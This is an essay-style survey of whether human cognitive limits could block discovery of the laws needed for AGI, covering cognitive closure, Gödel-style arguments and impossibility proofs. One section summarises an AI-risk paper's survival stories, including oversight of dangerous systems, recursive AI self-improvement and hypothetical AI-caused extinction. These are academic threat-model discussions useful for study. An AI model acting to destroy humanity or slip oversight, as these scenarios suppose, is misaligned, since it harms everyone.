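# Whether human intelligence is too limited to discover the laws needed to build AGI

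## The argument and its three premises

According to the argument from human limits, artificial general intelligence (AGI) may never exist because human minds, alone or together, may be too limited to complete the science needed to build it. AGI is a machine that can do, or learn to do, essentially any intellectual task a human can, and people disagree about whether any present system qualifies. Such a machine is presumably possible, since brains are physical things with general intelligence. Most doubts about AGI concern the machines rather than their builders, for example that computers lack something brains have or that current methods will stop producing progress.

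Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Building AGI requires certain laws.
2. Humans cannot discover all of these laws, because of what a mind can hold or what minds can pass to one another.
3. Nothing else will supply them.

So AGI will never exist, or will arrive only after a very long time.

Most of the doubts about human understanding come from philosophers of mind, while the claim that building AGI requires discovering laws comes mainly from AI researchers. The two groups do not always mean the same thing by "law."

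### What "laws" could mean

One possible meaning is a full explanation of how a brain produces human thought, including language, insight and perhaps consciousness. Another is a general theory of intelligence, which would let an engineer predict what an unbuilt design could do, much as aerodynamics lets an engineer predict whether a wing will generate lift. The most modest meaning is a recipe, a set of instructions that would produce an intelligent system whether or not anyone understood why they worked. Bakers, for example, had a recipe for leavened bread thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was.

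Premise 1 would be hard to defend if it meant that building AGI required a full explanation of human thought, since a machine might reach the same abilities by other means. *Toward the Starting Line* (2017), an early call for principles, concedes that an engineered AI "may end up looking very different from biological brain" but holds that researchers must still discover and understand the underlying principles.

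The remaining candidate is the general theory, which has current defenders. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) argues that AGI is "fundamentally theory limited". It disputes the belief, which it attributes to many AI researchers, that the limits are data, model capacity and variety of tasks, and that engineering will overcome them. The paper offers definitions and formal tools for a future theory but leaves the theory itself to others. Defenders of this view still have to show that large-scale trial and error could not produce AGI before such a theory is found. Engineers have already built a great deal using the "scaling laws", fragments of a predictive theory that relate a language model's accuracy to the computing power used on it.

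If "laws" means a recipe, premise 1 is close to a tautology, because anyone who builds AGI has followed some procedure that was sufficient. This is the safest version of premise 1, but it makes premise 2 much more ambitious. Premise 2 must then mean that humans cannot find a working procedure by any route, including tinkering, copying from the brain and luck. The usual evidence of human limits does not establish this. It concerns problems that people cannot understand, or theories too large for one researcher to master. Those are mostly difficulties in explaining things, so they are relevant when "laws" means a full explanation or a general theory.

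The argument therefore looks stronger than it is if we take premise 1 to be about a recipe and premise 2 to be about a full explanation. Each premise then seems plausible, but the conclusion does not follow from them. A sound version has to show either that builders need a theory, or that human limits obstruct tinkering as well as understanding.

### Kinds of limit

Premise 2 also needs a clearer definition of a limit. In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) distinguish two abilities that writers on the subject often treat as one. Representational access is the ability to form an accurate scientific description of something, with tools if necessary. Imaginative understanding is an intuitive grasp of a description one already has.

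Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Probably nobody can picture one the way they can picture a cube, but its properties are easy to calculate. A cube in *n* dimensions has 2ⁿ corners and *n* × 2ⁿ⁻¹ edges, so an ordinary cube has 8 corners and 12 edges, and a tesseract has 16 corners and 32 edges. Mathematicians therefore have representational access to the tesseract, though they may lack imaginative understanding of it. Similarly, physicists cannot visualise curved space-time as they would a falling apple, but satellite navigation depends on their description of it.

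Building a machine requires representational access. An engineer who can calculate what a design will do can build it, even if the result is baffling. The feeling that the mind is incomprehensible is therefore weak support for premise 2. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, had already used this distinction to argue against the philosopher Colin McGinn, who holds that human minds cannot reach the answers to certain problems.

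Limits can also be hard or soft. A hard limit is a point beyond which progress is impossible, whatever the effort. Prime numbers are presumably past a hard limit for dogs, since no amount of training will teach a dog to understand them. With a soft limit, progress takes more and more resources, but there is no point at which it must stop. Particle physics seems to have a soft limit, since physicists have needed larger and more expensive machines to find new particles but have kept finding them. Max Planck, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, expected science in general to become harder with each advance.

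Cognitive scaffolding, which includes writing, mathematics, instruments, computers and other people, lets people think what they could not with their brains alone. A climate scientist, for example, cannot run a climate model in her head, but she can run one on a computer. Since nobody proposes to build AGI without such aids, Premise 2 is worth discussing only as a claim about people who have them. This is why the premise mentions what minds can pass to one another as well as what one mind can hold.

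### Unattainable, delayed or unaffected

The "or" in the conclusion above joins two very different outcomes. AGI is unattainable if humans face a hard limit on something it requires and no other source of help exists. If the limit is soft, AGI is delayed, and the length of the delay depends on how fast the need for money, people and computing power grows compared with the supply. Human limits could also be real without affecting when AGI arrives. Humans might find a recipe for AGI without ever understanding their own thinking, or computing power might determine how fast AGI develops regardless of what anyone understands.

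The argument also depends on how AGI is defined. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) interprets "general" strictly, so that an AGI could learn tasks no human can, and humans themselves do not qualify. This definition may strengthen premise 2, since people would be trying to build something more capable than themselves. But it weakens the opening assumption that AGI is possible, because brains show that human-level intelligence is physically possible, not that a fully general mind is. Under the human-level definition, brains still serve as an existence proof. Without that proof, the argument from human limits would be hard to distinguish from a general doubt about whether AGI is possible.

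### The technical plateau

In the debate about AI risk, the scenario most similar to this argument is the technical plateau, one of four "survival stories" in *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025). The paper starts from a two-premise case for catastrophe: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. In each survival story, one of these premises fails. In the technical plateau, researchers never find out how to make systems that powerful, because "the science is too difficult". In the other three, humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau), the systems have goals that spare humanity (alignment), or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones (oversight).

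Cappelen and colleagues do not ask for whom the task would be too difficult, and the reasons they list for a plateau do not concern human cognitive limits. They suggest that the idea of superintelligence may be incoherent, because intelligence is a bundle of capacities that may not add up to one quantity a machine could have more of. They note the philosopher Nick Bostrom's reply that a mind could have ordinary thoughts but run a trillion times faster. They also suggest that scaling up language models may never produce planning, in which case AGI will need a new architecture. Human-written training data may run short, and models may learn poorly from machine-written substitutes. The point about architecture comes closest to premise 2, since somebody would have to think of the new design, but Cappelen and colleagues give no reason why humans could not.

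The planning and data worries are also about one way of building AI. In a June 2026 update to the blog post *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, its author regrets the word "plateau". Chess engines keep getting better but are not going to take over the world, and language models might likewise improve for years and still lack something essential. If so, this approach is limited, but that does not show that people cannot find another.

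Cappelen and colleagues offer three considerations against the plateau. First, AI systems at a roughly human level could improve AI, with each improvement speeding up the next. Second, millions of human-level systems running much of the economy and the weapons could be enough to cause a catastrophe, even without superintelligence. Third, scaling laws and the new abilities that appeared as models grew suggest that AGI is coming.

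Not all of these replies work against an argument from human limits. The self-improvement reply applies only once machines have reached human level, and premise 2 puts in doubt whether people can get them there. The reply would need the further claim that weaker systems can already do a useful share of the research. The point about millions of human-level systems lowers the target to AGI, but it assumes that AGI can be reached. The evidence from scaling is much more relevant, because it suggests that people may be able to find a recipe for AGI without a general theory.

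Cappelen and colleagues work with a horizon of a few thousand years, and they remark that the worries about planning and data may matter more for the next few decades than for millennia. On that horizon, a soft limit that delayed AGI by three centuries would not make the plateau story true. Only a hard limit, or a very steep soft one, could do that. In a footnote they add that research might also stall for lack of funding or because of the field's norms, and they leave it to the reader whether to call such a plateau technical or cultural. A plateau caused by a soft limit would probably be just as hard to classify, because the next step would still be possible but nobody would be willing to pay for it.

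To estimate the risk, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that each of the four stories fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Their sample figures for the technical plateau run from 0.05 to 0.9. Giving every story an even chance produces a 6.25% probability of destruction (0.5⁴), and ruling out the technical plateau while changing nothing else doubles it to 12.5%. These figures illustrate the method and don't rest on evidence about human minds. The choice of figure still matters in practice because, they argue, with a strong technical plateau, safety research could set aside extremely powerful AI and concentrate on lesser harms such as misinformation.

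The published commentaries mostly do not discuss the technical plateau. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, disputes only the case against alignment, and Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, discuss how to win support for a ban. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, raises an objection that is relevant to human limits, though he does not mention them. He argues that a list of survival stories may leave some out, in which case the method overstates the danger. Defining the stories broadly enough to cover everything does not help, because a scenario affects the estimate only if somebody has explicitly considered it. His example is a world of many rival superhuman AIs. The objection applies equally to human limits, which fall under the technical plateau by definition but do not appear among the reasons for or against it.

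In their replies, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper bound, but doubt that it is far off. They compare it to guessing whether a friend will skip a party, where some other cause is unlikely once one has allowed for illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter. The comparison seems too reassuring, since people have long experience of parties and none of completing a science of intelligence. In their reply to Kate Vredenburgh, they distinguish a technical plateau from the absence of AGI. If fairly weak AI systems drove humanity extinct over several centuries, that would not count as a technical plateau, because the systems would have been powerful enough to cause extinction.

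Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, questions the model's structure. He argues that the layers of safety are related, and that this makes the probability of doom higher than it first appears for someone with no reason to favour any outcome. Human limits could be one thing that links the layers. If people cannot work out the laws of intelligence but find a way to build AGI by chance, the plateau layer fails, and alignment and oversight probably become harder too, since both depend on understanding what has been built.

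### Who rejects which premise

Researchers who expect scaling to produce AGI reject premise 1, unless "laws" just means a recipe. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* accepts premise 1 for a general theory and, by working towards one, implicitly rejects premise 2. Boudry and colleagues reject premise 2 outright, because they see no limit to the ways people can extend and combine their aids to thought. Their opponents, including McGinn, Noam Chomsky and Jerry Fodor, come closest to defending it, although McGinn's own examples are consciousness, the self and free will, not the design of a machine. Fodor thought that every finite thinking system has thoughts it cannot think. This would apply to machines too, which slightly supports premise 3. Cappelen and colleagues reject premise 3 to the extent that they expect AI to improve AI. Landgrebe and Smith (2026),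 in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, hold a demanding form of premise 1, that a computer can reproduce intelligence only from an adequate mathematical model of it, and conclude that AGI is impossible. But they argue that mathematics cannot adequately model systems as complex as the mind, so on their view a more intelligent researcher would fail too.

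## The case that some truths are closed to human minds

A shortage of time, money or data slows science, but a hard limit on understanding would have to come from the kind of mind that humans have. Colin McGinn gave the standard definition of such a limit in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping that property or understanding that theory.

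Whether a truth is closed usually depends on the type of mind. Armadillos cannot grasp elementary arithmetic, though humans can. Monkeys presumably cannot grasp what an electron is, but electrons are no less real for that. A truth closed to humans could be just as ordinary, and even simple.

A mind can also notice a problem whose solution is closed to it. McGinn imagines a mind in which every idea is a copy of something perceived, as the philosopher David Hume wrongly believed of human minds. Such a mind could observe that heating a gas in a sealed container raises the pressure and wonder why, but it would never find out, because it could not form the concept of an atom. In *Problems in Philosophy*, McGinn (1993) adds a race of intelligent beings who cannot conceive of gaps inside solid objects. They see a deep philosophical puzzle in how anyone can compress an object or cut it in two, though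 elementary atomic theory answers it. McGinn suspects that much of human philosophy is puzzling because humans lack the concepts to answer its questions.

### Why there might be gaps

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. He models this distinction on his theory of language, which holds that children learn human languages easily because their language faculty has a definite structure, and that the same structure prevents the faculty from learning other possible languages. Chomsky supposes that people also have a "science-forming faculty", which opens some theories to them and excludes others. On this view, the structure that makes an ability possible also limits it, and he thinks that anyone who accepts modern biology must regard the existence of such limits as a "truism".

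A problem is closed to the human mind only if none of the mind's faculties can solve it. McGinn points out that if our language faculty could not handle a particular language, we might still work it out laboriously by treating it as a problem in theory construction. He compares the mind to a Swiss army knife, on which one blade can sometimes do another's job.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor claims that every finite mind is unable to think some thoughts, because its built-in structure restricts what it can represent. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues from evolution instead. As Boudry and colleagues summarise his argument, natural selection is economical and produces quick, adequate solutions to the problems in an organism's surroundings. If our ancestors could reproduce without understanding the universe at large, the brainpower to understand it would have been wasted.

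Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, replies to such arguments that biology constrains how people represent the world, but that this does not show there is anything in the world they cannot represent. Alien scientists might describe electrons in terms that no human could follow, and humans could still have a good theory of electrons. This is a fair objection to anyone who concludes that some truths are closed to the mind just because the mind has a structure. Vlerick also says that people who use scaffolding such as mathematics and instruments have an infinite number of possible representations. But an infinite collection can still leave things out, as the set of even numbers leaves out the odd ones.

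It seems reasonable, then, to expect that some truths are beyond human understanding, but the general arguments of Chomsky, Fodor and Pinker don't show which ones. Anyone who uses these arguments to claim that humans can't build AGI has to show that building it requires one of those truths.

### The gap McGinn names

McGinn thinks that some natural property of the brain must explain how it produces consciousness, and that humans can never form a concept of that property. People can look for it in two ways, by introspection and by studying the brain. Introspection shows people their conscious states but not how those states depend on the brain. Studying the brain relies on the senses, which present things as laid out in space, and McGinn cannot imagine any spatial property that would explain how a lump of tissue has experiences.

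Scientists can infer things they cannot perceive. They arrived at the idea of molecules, for example, by imagining much smaller versions of visible objects. But McGinn thinks this kind of inference always stays too close to what we perceive to explain consciousness. He argues that physical observations of the brain can be explained by other physical properties alone. Explaining them does not require consciousness, so it does not require whatever explains consciousness either.

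This last step is the least convincing. McGinn considers the two sources of evidence separately, but a scientist asking why a certain brain state goes with a certain experience would use both together. She would be trying to explain the correlation, which already includes consciousness.

In the 1993 book, McGinn also suggests why human understanding fails here. He conjectures that people understand a subject by breaking it into simple elements and finding the rules by which the elements combine and change. He calls this pattern CALM, for "combinatorial atomism with lawlike mappings". In physics, particles make up objects, and laws connect an object's earlier states to its later ones. In linguistics, words make up sentences according to a grammar. In geometry, lines and planes make up figures. McGinn suggests that consciousness, the self, meaning, free will and knowledge cannot be understood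 this way, and that people keep trying because they have no other way of making things intelligible.

He offers all this tentatively. He asks readers for "mere respect" towards the hypothesis and leaves belief up to them, and he admits that he has no theory of the limits of reason comparable to the linguists' theory of grammar. In *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, an undated essay on his website, McGinn calls closure "a biological law" but finds the explanations offered for it "not very impressive".

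If McGinn is right about consciousness, greater intelligence would not help us understand it. Descendants with much larger frontal lobes would still be baffled if they formed their concepts from perception and introspection. If the laws of intelligence were closed to us in the same way, a machine that formed concepts as humans do would also fail to discover them. That would support premise 3 (that nothing else will supply the laws) as well as premise 2. McGinn allows that a very different kind of mind, one that thought about brains the way people think about numbers, might find the problem of consciousness easy.

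### The cost of thinking

In his essay *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022, revised 2024), David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute looks well beyond consciousness. He thinks it very unlikely that human science and mathematics could ever cover the whole of physical reality.

Wolpert starts by observing that a high level of abstract intelligence has rarely evolved, while vision, hearing and defence against microbes are extremely common even though they all require complicated mechanisms. He thinks the simplest explanation is that the disadvantages of such intelligence usually outweigh its benefits to an animal. Weight for weight, brains use more energy than any other organ except the heart and liver. Natural selection should therefore have left humans with roughly the minimum intelligence that a social omnivore needed on the African savanna. He cites working memory,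 which he puts at no more than seven items, as an example of how little that was.

If a complete science requires mental abilities that neither helped our ancestors survive nor were by-products of abilities that did, then selection would not have favored brains that used energy on those abilities, and humans do not have them. This inference is valid, but the energy that brains use cannot show that any such abilities exist, and humans discovered quantum mechanics even though it did not help our ancestors survive.

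Wolpert acknowledges this difficulty, describing a "chasm" between what survival required and what people like Einstein achieved. He suggests that a feedback loop may have opened it, in which language, tools and culture extended what people could think, and people then used their extended thinking to improve the tools. But he doubts that the loop has given humans any wholly new kind of ability, rather than more of the old kinds. Such a limit would be a serious worry for anyone hoping to complete physics, but less so for AGI, since the old abilities, greatly enlarged, would only have to be good enough for one piece of engineering.

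### Counting the species that fail

Wolpert also makes a statistical argument from other species. Every other species that has ever lived has lacked some of the mental abilities needed to understand physical reality fully, because human science contains things that none of their members could understand. Whether humans have all of these abilities is unknown. Wolpert suggests applying Laplace's rule of succession, though he admits this is crude, and concludes that humans are overwhelmingly likely to lack some of them too.

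He does not do the calculation, but it is short. The rule gives the probability that the next case will be like the previous ones when there is no other information. Let *p* be the proportion of species that fail, and suppose that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the outset. If all *n* species examined so far have failed, the probability that the next one fails is

∫₀¹ *p*ⁿ⁺¹ d*p* ÷ ∫₀¹ *p*ⁿ d*p* = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

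The probability that it succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). For a billion species, this gives humans about one chance in a billion.

The calculation depends on the assumption that humans are one more draw from the same collection as the other species. If the trait in question is changed from "understand physical reality fully" to "do algebra", the same billion species fail and the rule again gives humans one chance in a billion, yet humans can do algebra. Writing or spaceflight would produce the same mistake. The rule fails for exactly the traits that set humans apart from other animals, and the ability to do science is one of them. Wolpert's scoring builds in this problem because he fails the other species by comparing them with human science, a test humans pass by definition.

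A more relevant sample would be other species that have developed a science. We know of none, so *n* = 0 and the rule gives 1/2, which only reflects the lack of data. Changing the reference class moves the answer from one in a billion to even odds. Related species are also not independent trials, but correcting for this changes the answer much less, because even a thousand independent lineages would give a 99.9% probability of failure.

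Humans may well be unable to understand everything about physical reality. But the record of other species is very weak evidence for this, and building AGI does not require understanding everything.

Wolpert's other statistical argument is more plausible. The range of mental abilities on Earth has grown over evolutionary time, and if the trend continues, future organisms will have abilities that no living species has. But this argument is awkward for anyone who doubts AGI, because it implies that minds more capable than ours will appear.

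### Finite strings of symbols

Wolpert's most original argument concerns the form of human thought. Every mathematical statement is a finite sequence of symbols from a finite stock ("1 + 1 = 2" has five), every proof is a finite sequence of such statements, and physicists write their theories in mathematics. Human language has the same form. Wolpert finds it suspicious that language, which developed largely for conversation around the campfire, should also suit the deepest structure of reality. An ant that could formulate rules only in terms of pheromone trails might likewise believe that such rules suited reality.

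Wolpert is similarly suspicious of category theory, a branch of mathematics which shows that almost all other branches are variations on one very simple structure. Many mathematicians find this beautiful, but Wolpert wonders whether mathematics looks so simple because beings with simple minds made it.

Wolpert worries that humans may lack some concept as basic as that of a question. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, cannot answer questions about physics, but it also has no idea that questions can be asked. Mathematicians have studied systems with infinitely long sentences, but they define and reason about these systems using finite sentences, so Wolpert thinks they can only refer to something they cannot directly conceive. He acknowledges that his own essay is also a finite string of symbols, and that its argument may be incomplete for that reason.

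It is hard to know what would count for or against this, since nobody could give an example of a concept that humans cannot have. But for AGI the answer is fairly definite. A computer program is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, and so is the list of numbers that makes up a trained neural network. If any digital computer can be generally intelligent, a complete description of it has exactly the form that Wolpert thinks human thought is limited to. The human genome is also a finite string, with about three billion letters from an alphabet of four, and in the right surroundings it is enough to grow a brain.

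A theory of why such a program worked might still require concepts that humans cannot form. People would then never have the general theory, but the form of their thought would not prevent them from finding the recipe.

Wolpert thinks that, despite human limits, successors with far greater abilities, whether biological or artificial, will probably exist within 50 to 100 years. He thinks the artificial ones are more likely to be networks of interacting AIs than one powerful system. He proposes asking these successors what humans cannot conceive.

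### From consciousness to capability

McGinn's mystery is how brain tissue gives rise to experience, while the definition of AGI concerns only what a machine can do. Fodor drew a similar distinction in *Too hard for our kind of mind*, his review of a collection of McGinn's papers in the London Review of Books. He separated the question of how anything material could be conscious from the questions of how it could be rational and how it could be about something, as a belief is about the world. He thought the question about rationality had the beginnings of an answer, because rational thought may be a kind of computation, and people understand computation well enough to build computers. Cognitive scientists had made this progress while ignoring consciousness. Fodor also doubted that any ability requires consciousness.

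If he is right, a machine could do everything AGI requires without having any experiences, so McGinn's mystery would not prevent people from building one. This concession is more significant because Fodor did not oppose the idea of closure in general.

McGinn also says that people are adept at explaining actions by beliefs and desires, and "not entirely out of our depth" in devising theories of language, although he thinks these are more complex achievements than consciousness. Linguistics and mathematics are two of his model cases of the CALM pattern. A computer program combines elementary operations under exact rules, which fits the pattern very well, so his conjecture gives some reason to think that humans could understand an intelligent program.

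A defender of closure could reply that the mystery of consciousness extends to mental representation. McGinn holds that a complete theory of how mental states represent things requires a theory of consciousness, because what a visual experience represents is bound up with what it is like to have it. Fodor responds by asking what a complete explanation is and whether there are any examples. In any case, an engineer needs only an explanation good enough to build with.

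McGinn mentions in a footnote a more threatening possibility, Chomsky's suggestion that what causes behaviour may be a mystery to human investigators. What a person decides to say or do in an unfamiliar situation is very close to what an AGI would have to get right. McGinn's picture of the mind as a set of separate faculties suggests how this mystery might arise. Children learn to interpret other people without effort, but people may be unable to explain that ability with the faculty they use to construct theories. He compares using one faculty to explain another to using the kidneys to pump blood. Common sense and the ability to see what is relevant are plausible candidates for abilities that people can't explain, since they use them constantly and can hardly say how.

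This argument seems to be the best case that closure would keep humans from building AGI, but it is incomplete. A faculty we cannot understand by reflection may still be open to study from outside, through experiments on behaviour and the brain. And if engineers can train a machine on examples of good judgement, they may not need to explain judgement at all.

### Knowing that a mystery is permanent

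The philosopher Daniel Dennett objects that anyone who calls a question unanswerable has opened it to investigation, which may prove them wrong. Boudry and colleagues develop this objection by arguing that, to know humans will never explain consciousness, McGinn must know something about consciousness, something about the human mind, and why the two do not match. On his own view, he should not be able to know that much about consciousness.

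McGinn can partly defend himself, because he claims to know only what the explanation is not like. A person can know that none of the keys on a ring will open a door without knowing what is behind the door. But they have to know the keys and the lock fairly well, and McGinn concedes that he has no worked-out theory of human reason.

Dennett's second objection is to the comparison with animals, because humans understand questions about consciousness, whereas a monkey does not understand questions about electrons. He imagines a library containing every possible book. One of them must be the best account of consciousness in short English sentences and fewer than five hundred pages, and he sees no reason why people who can understand each sentence could not understand the book. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel goes further and holds, as a conceptual truth, that anyone who can formulate a problem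 can formulate its solution.

Demircioğlu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, replies that some truths are closed to animals for reasons unrelated to whether they understand questions, so the comparison with humans still holds. He also observes that understanding a question can take very little. Someone who asks what property physicists call "space-time" has understood a question about space-time, but that doesn't guarantee they could follow the answer.

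If a program short enough to fit in one book could produce AGI, Dennett's library would contain that program too. But a 500-page book with 2,000 characters per page has a million characters, and even with an alphabet of only 30 characters there are 30<sup>1,000,000</sup> such books, a number about 1.5 million digits long. People might be able to read the right book but have no practical way of finding it. That would be a search problem, which better methods can reduce, and it would not mean that the truths needed to build AGI are closed to human minds.

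One version of closure, which Boudry and colleagues attribute to Kriegel, avoids Dennett's first objection. It holds that humans are also ignorant of why the question seems mysterious to them. This version is more modest than McGinn's in that it leaves the cause of the failure unknown, although Boudry and colleagues call it "more consistent (and radical)". Kriegel is an unlikely proponent, since he argues directly against McGinn's thesis, according to Demircioğlu (2017) in *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism*, which disputes Kriegel's reasoning. But Kriegel does accept that an evolved mind must be ignorant of some things in principle.

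The modest version avoids the objection because it does not say why some truths are closed to human minds. For the same reason, it cannot show that the laws needed to build AGI are among them. Anyone who explains what it is about human concepts that shuts out the laws of intelligence gives researchers something to work on. Without such an explanation, there are no grounds for thinking that these laws are closed rather than undiscovered.

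## Attempted proofs that minds cannot be modelled or learned

McGinn offered closure as a conjecture about human concepts. Several other arguments are meant to prove, by logic or mathematics, that people cannot fully model a mind or that no machine can learn to behave like one. A successful proof would settle the question no matter how ingenious researchers were.

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys dozens of impossibility results that bear on AI and finds that some are too specific to apply widely or depend on unstated assumptions. A theorem can be correct and still not apply to anything people want to build, and this is usually the problem with proofs about minds.

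### Can a brain hold a model of itself?

According to a saying attributed to the physicist Emerson Pugh, if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. The idea seems to be that understanding a brain means having a model of it in one's head, and that a brain has no room for a complete model of itself.

This can be turned into a proof. Suppose a brain can be in 2ⁿ states, and the part of it that holds the model can be in only 2ᵐ states, where *m* is smaller than *n* because the rest of the brain does other things. There are then fewer possible models than brain states, so some states must share a model. With *n* = 3 and *m* = 2, for example, eight brain states share four models. No brain can therefore hold, in one part of itself, a model that distinguishes every state of the whole brain.

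This argument is sound, but it concerns a record of exact states, and understanding how something works rarely requires one. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones takes a million bits to write out, but a short sentence can describe it. Brains also contain much repetition, and the genome that guides their growth is far smaller than a list of their connections. A person's memories may not compress as well, but building AGI doesn't require them.

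A machine can even contain a complete description of its own structure. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* recounts how the mathematician John von Neumann showed that a machine needs such a description to reproduce itself. He avoided an endless series of descriptions within descriptions by having the machine use the description twice, first as instructions for building the new machine and then as something to copy without interpreting it. Living cells use their DNA in the same two ways.

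The counting argument also assumes that the model has to fit inside the brain. A human brain has something like 100 trillion connections between neurons. At four bytes per connection, a list of their strengths would take up 400 terabytes, or about twenty large hard disks. Nobody knows whether four bytes would be enough, but a list a thousand times as long could still be stored, though it would be expensive.

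People can also divide a model among themselves, as the designers of an airliner do. This works only if the subject has parts they can study more or less separately, but the counting argument gives no reason to think the brain lacks such parts.

The argument applies again if a group tries to model itself completely, along with its notebooks and computers. The universe is the extreme case because there is nowhere outside it to put the model, and Brcic and Yampolskiy report a theorem that nothing inside the universe can model all of it. They also sketch their own proof that no agent can be perfectly self-aware. But the builders of AGI need to model only a machine, which can be much simpler than the whole group working on it.

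### Gödel's disjunction

In a 1951 lecture, the logician Kurt Gödel drew a conclusion about minds from his second incompleteness theorem. The theorem concerns formal systems, whose proofs a computer could check step by step. If such a system includes basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, then it cannot prove its own consistency. Gödel had found a way to express "this system is consistent" as a statement about whole numbers, so there is always at least one truth about whole numbers that the system cannot prove.

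Suppose some formal system *S* can prove exactly the arithmetic that a human mind can prove. If *S* is consistent, then its consistency is an arithmetical truth that the mind can never prove. If no such *S* exists, no machine can match the mind even in arithmetic. Gödel concluded in the lecture that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" (quoted in Charlesworth, 2019, *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*) or there are arithmetical problems it can never solve.

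Gödel's theorem does not decide between these alternatives. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose have argued for the first, which would mean that no ordinary computer could do everything human mathematicians can. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf examined Lucas's argument in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967) and found that it supports a much weaker conclusion. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a mathematician is a machine, and that the program *P* lists every arithmetical statement she can prove.
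2. Suppose she can also prove that *P* is her program and that everything she proves is true.
3. She can then prove that *P* never lists a contradiction.
4. That is an arithmetical statement, so *P* must list it.
5. But by Gödel's theorem, *P* cannot list it if *P* is consistent.

These suppositions cannot all be true. Lucas would reject the first and conclude that the mathematician is not a machine. Benacerraf pointed out that she might equally be a machine that cannot find out which machine it is.

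That would be a strange fact about self-knowledge, but it would not stop her from building *P*. She could write every line of the program and find that it agreed with her on every problem she tried, though she could not prove both that it matched her own reasoning and that her reasoning was sound. The theorem would still allow a colleague who starts from stronger assumptions to prove that *P* is consistent. In remarks that the logician Hao Wang published in 1974, Gödel accepted that a machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might even discover it by experience, but they could not prove that it was equivalent.

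The disjunction also assumes that human reasoning is consistent, which is false of actual people. In an ordinary formal system, anyone who has proved both a statement and its negation can prove anything, including 0 = 1 and the consistency of the system. As Charlesworth points out, a single contradiction in human reasoning would defeat the argument, and human reasoning contains many. Two mathematicians published separate proofs of the four colour theorem, about colouring maps, in 1879 and 1880, and each proof went unrefuted for more than a decade. Psychologists have also found considerable evidence that people do not reason only by formal rules.

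### The COAT Theorem

Charlesworth wanted a similar result that would apply to people who make mistakes. His Comprehensibility Theorem (2014) still places limited requirements of correctness on the reasoner. The COAT Theorem, which he published in 2016 and defends in the 2019 paper, does without them. (The name stands for "Computationalism-impossible Or 'Absolute' Truth".)

In this theorem an agent is just a function from inputs to outputs. It could be a person, a team of people with computers, an AI system or a rock that never answers. Charlesworth assumes only that finitely many symbols are enough to write each input and output, that the agent's first answer is final, and that the agent has no outside help. The relevant inputs are questions about whether a given computer program will eventually halt or will run for ever. For any agent, at least one of the following is true:

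- No computer program can reproduce the agent's answers.
- There is a particular program about which the agent cannot give the right answer.

The reasoning is close to Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can solve every halting problem. If a program *M* reproduces the agent's answers, one can write another program, *D*, that uses *M* to compute the agent's answer to whether *D* halts. *D* then runs for ever if the answer is that it halts, and halts if the answer is that it runs for ever. If the agent never answers, *D* waits for ever, and the agent has still failed to give the right answer.

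The question "Will you answer no to this question?" has a similar effect. The person asked cannot correctly answer yes or no, though a bystander can easily see the correct answer once that person has spoken.

Charlesworth combines the theorem with the computer scientist Donald Knuth's criterion that people really understand something only after teaching it to a computer. He concludes that humans cannot fully comprehend human cognition. If no program can reproduce their answers, they cannot teach a computer to do so. If some program can, there is a truth about a variant of that program that they cannot master. The result applies to any finite group of people, with or without computers, so the replies to Pugh's saying do not work here.

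However, an agent falls short of comprehending "fully" if it fails on just one question that someone has constructed from its own answers. Every AI system fails on such a question too, and so would any AGI. Humans have this blind spot only if a program that simulates them can exist. Charlesworth says the blind spot remains however they obtained the program, so his result is compatible with humans having written it.

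The theorem gives no reason to believe the other possibility, that no program can reproduce human answers, which would be a greater obstacle to copying a mind exactly. Charlesworth's example of this possibility is a person whose mathematical thinking depends on true physical randomness that no computer could adequately imitate, and he notes that some neuroscientists would doubt that human thinking works this way. Even if it did, a machine could have the human abilities that AGI requires without giving exactly the same answers as any human.

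### Mathematics for complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith, who hold that mathematics cannot adequately model the mind, made their case at book length in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023). Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument in detail. Its main steps are:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
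3. Such a model of a complex system is mathematically impossible.
4. So AGI is impossible.

Step 3 depends on two features of complex systems. First, averages lose essential information about them. Tossing one coin a thousand times gives much the same information as tossing a thousand coins once, but nobody could work out what to say in one conversation by averaging a thousand others. Second, their behaviour depends on more than the last step or two. A reply may refer to something said an hour earlier, or last year. Landgrebe and Smith infer that no distribution could supply adequate training data for language. They add that an approximate model's errors will grow exponentially.

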